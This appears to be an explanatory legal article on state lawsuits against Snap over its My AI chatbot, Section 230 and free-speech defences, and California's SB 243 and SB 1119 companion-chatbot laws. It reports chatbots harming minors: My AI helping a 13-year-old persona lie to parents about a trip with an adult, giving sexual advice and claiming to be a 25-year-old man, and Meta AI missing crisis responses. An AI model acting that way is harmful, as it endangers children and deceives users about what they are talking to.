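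The First Amendment defence applies better to the parts of the lawsuit about who can use Snapchat than to the claims about My AI. The First Amendment gives little protection to false statements that a company makes to sell its product, so the defence would be weak if Utah proves that Snap lied about safety. The unconscionability claim is more vulnerable to that defence because it would punish Snap partly for what My AI says. A court might first have to decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, a question that also came up in the Character.AI case.

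The second defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If one Snapchat user sends another a harmful message, Section 230 will often protect Snap from liability. Snap argues that the law also covers decisions about features such as disappearing messages and recommendations, and that Utah can't avoid it by calling its claims misrepresentation or failure to warn.

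Section 230 is harder to apply to My AI's answers because no other user writes them. The law protects a company only for other people's information, and it counts anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. Snap appears at least partly responsible for My AI's answers because it writes the chatbot's rules, supplies the age signal and sometimes the city, and presents the chatbot as its own.

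Snap's best counterargument is probably that OpenAI's model generates the words in reply to a user's question, which would make another company the provider. Snap could also compare My AI to a search engine that summarises what other people have written. The first argument is stronger for Snap than for OpenAI, but the phrase "in part" is a problem for both companies.

The two defences are also hard to combine. Claiming free speech protection for the answers as Snap's own expression would undermine its Section 230 defence, which applies only to somebody else's speech. Snap could instead rely on users' right to receive the answers. Utah's case has a related difficulty, because it treats My AI's "I'm safe to use" as an assurance from Snap, which works only if the chatbot's statements count as the company's.

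Even if Snap won completely on Section 230, some claims might survive because Snap's statement to the Senate, its privacy policy and its transfers of data to OpenAI are its own conduct.

### What the courts have decided

Snap raised these defences in federal court before Utah sued. The state had notified Snap of alleged privacy violations on 22 May 2025 and given it until 22 June to fix them. Snap sued on 19 June and asked for an emergency order to stop the state from suing under the privacy law. Judge Jill Parrish of the US District Court for the District of Utah denied the request in her *Memorandum Decision and Order Denying Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, and Utah sued on 30 June.

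Judge Parrish dismissed Snap's lawsuit against Utah on 24 March 2026. She declined to hear it because it might interfere with the case in state court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). Federal courts generally decline to hear such lawsuits unless the state is acting in bad faith or the circumstances are extraordinary. MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026) reports that she found neither.

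Utah won the right to continue its case in state court. The ruling did not decide whether Snap had deceived anyone, whether My AI was unsafe, or whether free speech or Section 230 protects Snap. Snap can still raise those defences there.

That case appears to have produced no ruling on the claims about My AI. The Utah Attorney General's *Social media litigation* timeline lists no developments in the case after the filing, but the timeline is incomplete, since it omits the federal dismissal. West Virginia's lawsuit is only a month old.

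The evidence behind the states' allegations varies a good deal:

| Allegation about My AI | State | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave harmful advice to personas aged 13 and 15 | Both | The tests of March 2023 |
| Gave a 15-year-old persona sexual advice about a teacher | Utah | The state's own test, with a screenshot |
| Kept chatting with users who said they were under 13 | Utah | The state's own tests, with screenshots |
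| Claimed to be a 25-year-old man | West Virginia | Press reports from 2023 |
| Reached the public after too little testing | Both | Internal remarks that Utah quotes |
| Uses location in Ghost Mode | Both | Snap's support page |
| Sends conversations to OpenAI and Microsoft | Both | Snap's account to the ICO |

The last two practices are the best documented because Snap has described them itself, but whether it told users about them clearly enough is still in dispute. A trial matters most for the claim about testing, because only the full internal messages can show what the managers meant by "reckless".

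## Do the laws that followed the Character.AI and Meta AI cases cover My AI?

Utah and West Virginia have to address My AI under consumer laws that don't mention chatbots. California now has two laws written for companion chatbots, and both probably cover My AI. The first, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 but would have done little about the advice My AI gave Raskin's 13-year-old. The second, SB 1119, goes much further, though most of it does not apply until July 2027. Legislators passed both laws with newer cases than My AI in mind.

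### What the later cases added

Character.AI is an app for talking to invented characters, many created by other users. Megan Garcia sued the company in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia alleged that the app had drawn him into a dependent and sexualised relationship.

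Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its characters wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, writing that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the output, an argument Snap could also make. Her preliminary ruling does not bind the court in Utah. Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, so Conway never had to return to the question.

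By then Character.AI had changed its product. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, and it limited those chats to two hours a day in the meantime.

The Meta case began in August 2025, when Reuters reported that Meta's internal chatbot rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples allowing such conversations were mistakes, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, but that they would still be able to use its general assistant.

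| | My AI | Character.AI | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | One built-in chatbot, presented as a friend | Role-play characters | General assistant, with characters alongside it |
| How minors reached it | Already in their Snapchat chat list | By going to a separate app or website | Already in Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook |
| Best-known evidence | Testers' transcripts | A death, with logs of the chats | A leaked policy |

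Setzer's logs record a real child's conversations over months, but they can't establish whether the chats caused his death. No comparable record for My AI is public. Meta's leaked policy is evidence of what the company was willing to allow, whereas a bad transcript may only show that a safeguard failed. Snap's written rules for My AI take the opposite approach to Meta's, but Utah alleges that Snap knew the chatbot often broke them.

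### The case against all such products, and an objection

The *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) makes the advocates' case most fully. Torney, a senior director at Common Sense Media, gave it to a US Senate subcommittee that September. Much of the testimony applies to My AI, though it does not mention the chatbot. Torney objected that Meta AI appears among a teenager's real friends in direct messages, as My AI does in Snapchat, and that nobody could turn Meta AI off. Snap had already addressed the second objection for families who use its parental controls.

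Common Sense Media tested several chatbots with accounts modelled on teenagers. Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations where testers clearly referred to suicide or self-harm. In another test, a tester posing as a 14-year-old described sexual contact with a teacher, and Meta AI kept asking questions but never suggested telling an adult. Utah later recorded a very similar failure with My AI and the Spanish teacher. Meta said repeatedly that it had fixed such problems, but the testers were still getting harmful answers four days before the hearing.

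Torney also suggested that safeguards weaken in long chats because the growing conversation pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. That may apply less to My AI, because Snap sends its rules and the age signal with each question. A long run of earlier messages could still outweigh them.

According to the testimony, 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions. That figure shows how widely teenagers have used them more than how attached they are to them. K-12 Dive reports that in a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, one in three teenagers had used them for social interaction and relationships, a category that includes conversation practice.

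Torney wanted companies to keep companion features away from under-18s, test their products for safety and report failures. He also wanted Congress to make companies liable for harm. His definition of a companion includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT when people use them for emotional support, so it would include My AI.

Grouping the products this way is a problem because they fail differently. Setzer's case concerned months of role-play, and a limit on daily use might have helped. In the My AI tests, the chatbot gave bad advice within a few messages, which a time limit would not have prevented. Ambrose (2026) makes a related argument in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose prefers safeguards aimed at documented harms, along with parental controls, to blanket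 bans that would also cut children off from useful tools.

The objection is a good argument against a single remedy for every chatbot, but a weaker one against a duty to test for harm, because the tests could vary by product.

### What SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. According to the text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", including by showing human traits and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The law exempts three kinds of product:

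- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance
- video game characters that can talk only about the game, and not about mental health, self-harm or sex
- stand-alone voice assistants that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response

Some duties apply whatever the user's age. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must say clearly that it is not one. The company must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish the details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

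The company has three more duties toward anyone it "knows" is a minor. It must tell the minor that the chatbot is AI. By default, it must also send a reminder at least every three hours during continuing use that the chatbot isn't human and that the minor should take a break. Finally, it must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

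From July 2027, companies must report their protocols and their number of crisis referrals each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. A high number could mean that many users are in distress, or just that the company is good at noticing them. The law doesn't require companies to report how often the chatbot gave a harmful answer.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs and damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

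### The 13-year-old's conversation under SB 243

Suppose that in 2026 a real 13-year-old in California has the same conversation with My AI that Raskin had. My AI congratulates her on meeting a 31-year-old man, helps her lie to her parents about a trip with him and advises her on having sex for the first time.

My AI very probably meets the definition of a companion chatbot. Snap itself presents it as a friend. The law's definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of, which weakens any reply Snap could make that most people ask My AI about films, sports and maths. The exemption for productivity tools covers only those with no other use. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. chatbot bill may make AI assistants into liabilities* that the definition might reach ordinary virtual assistants, and My AI fits it more clearly than they do.

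My AI is least certain to meet the definition's requirement that a chatbot be able to sustain a relationship. It receives earlier messages with each question, but the ICO redacted how many. The number may not matter much, because SB 243 does not refer to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out this difference from a New York law passed the same year.

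Snap would probably "know" that this girl is a minor, because she gave her age when she registered. Whether the model took her age into account doesn't matter, since the duty falls on the company. It is much less clear whether Snap would "know" that a 13-year-old who registered as 20 is a minor. Snap's software might infer that she is under 18, or she might tell My AI her age, but SB 243 does not specify whether either counts as knowledge.

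The law falls short in its clause on sexual content. My AI sent no images. Sexual intercourse is "sexually explicit conduct" under the federal definition that SB 243 borrows, but My AI told the girl how to make the occasion nicer without directly stating that she should have sex. A court could treat the congratulations and the advice together as encouragement, but the word "directly" makes that difficult. The clause does not cover the help with lying to her parents.

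Even if My AI gave an answer that the law's wording prohibits, that would not prove a violation, because the law requires only reasonable measures to prevent such answers. Snap could point to its written rules, the age signal and its moderation software. Its defence would have been weaker in March 2023, before My AI took account of users' birth dates.

The remaining duties would not have helped the girl much, because Snap already labels My AI as AI and a short chat would end before the three-hour reminder.

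Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, tried to close two of these gaps with another bill, SB 300. LegiList's *SB 300* says it would have replaced actual knowledge with "constructive knowledge", which generally covers what a company should have known. The bill would also have covered sexually explicit material of any kind, including text. It stalled on 30 August 2026, when the Assembly moved it to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026).

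### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). The bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, and engaging in sexually explicit interactions with a child.

AB 1064 would have made testers' transcripts much stronger evidence. The tests can't show how often My AI fails, but under the bill it could have been enough to show that failures are possible. Snap might have argued that advice about candles is not a sexually explicit interaction, but the warning in its own launch post would have made it harder to argue that nobody could foresee worse responses.

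The same feature of the bill helps explain the veto. Newsom wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, according to Newsday (2025). According to PYMNTS, he added that the state could not prepare young people for a future full of AI by keeping them from using it. Developers can make bad answers less likely but can't rule them out, so a strict reading of "foreseeably capable" might have barred minors from almost every chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff* is less generous, saying the governor largely sided with technology groups that had lobbied hard.

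Newsom promised to develop a new bill in 2026 that built on SB 243, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

### SB 1119 and assessment before release

Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. California calls it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

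SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it should apply to My AI if SB 243 does. Unlike SB 243, it doesn't depend on whether a company "knows" a user is a minor. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives Snap a choice between determining users' ages, mainly from age data sent by the phone's operating system or app store, and giving every user the protections meant for children. The age data should identify some children who lied to Snapchat about their age, but not those whose phones also have the wrong age.

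From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. The assessment must cover several kinds of harm, including foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm. The company must also describe its methods and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. A law like this would have required Snap to do that work before the paid trial in 2023. Unlike the UK rules, the California law does not require companies to consult a regulator when a high risk remains.

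My AI is already on the market, so the duty to assess it would start with its next substantial modification, which the law defines as an update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. A new underlying model would probably qualify.

An existing chatbot needs its first independent audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. It also needs one before the company releases a substantial modification that its own assessment finds more dangerous to children. Products that launch after the 2029 deadline need an audit before release. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, but Snap does not qualify because its revenue is several billion dollars a year.

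The law also lists behaviour that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent with children. Compared with SB 243, it would reach more of the answers from March 2023, but not all of them:

| My AI's answer | SB 243 | SB 1119's list |
|---|---|---|
| How to set the mood for sex | Probably not | Probably not |
| How to lie to parents about a trip with an adult | No | Possibly, as discouraging a child from raising a safety concern |
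| How to hide a bruise and avoid questions about a secret | No | Probably, for the same reason |
| How to mask the smell of alcohol and marijuana | No | Possibly, as encouraging their use |
| How to keep Snapchat on a device parents don't know about | No | Probably, as helping a child conceal use |

Surprisingly, SB 1119 still does not expressly prohibit My AI's answer about sex. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the clause on telling them to have sex. Its own list covers obscene material, sexual deepfakes and a chatbot that expresses romantic interest in a child, but not advice about sex with someone else. The risk assessment would have to cover that advice, since sexual exploitation by an adult is a foreseeable physical harm. However, a family could not sue over a missing assessment, because families can sue only over failures in the required safeguards and settings,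 and only when a child has suffered actual harm. Public prosecutors can enforce the rest, with penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation.

There also seems to be a six-month gap. The deletion has no delayed start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the main replacement duties don't begin until July 2027.

### The bills in Congress

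The GUARD Act, the leading federal bill on companion chatbots, would ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

The bill might not cover My AI. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the original definition of a companion would cover general tools such as ChatGPT, and senators narrowed it. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee published refers to chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, for example through "persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment". Snap presents My AI as a friend, but the published tests mostly show it being agreeable, which is not quite the same as showing affection. Hawley's office says the bill includes a ban, criminal penalties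 and disclosure rules, but mentions no risk assessment or audit before release.

Congress is also considering broader packages on children's online safety. The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The rival Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would give social media platforms a duty of care to prevent certain harms to minors. That duty might extend to My AI because Snapchat is such a platform, but it would not in itself require platforms to assess a product before launch. The House left the duty out, and the two chambers had not settled their differences by October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

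### What Snap would have to change

Snap's best-documented changes to My AI, including the age signal and the parental off switch, came before SB 243, so they were not responses to it. It is unclear whether Snap has changed the chatbot because of the new laws.

SB 1119 will require some visible changes if My AI stays open to minors in California. By default, Snap will have to limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day, and stop My AI from carrying memories from one conversation into the next, with some leeway for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent with a linked account will be able to relax those settings. The law will also bar Snap from using personal information from minors' chats to target advertising at them. This only partly addresses the advocates' complaint about advertising, because Snap may still show minors labelled advertisements based on their age, their approximate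 location or an interest in a product that they express during the session, though it may not use that information to profile them. Snap will also have to take reasonable measures to stop My AI from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, but the law does not forbid Snap to present the chatbot as a friend.
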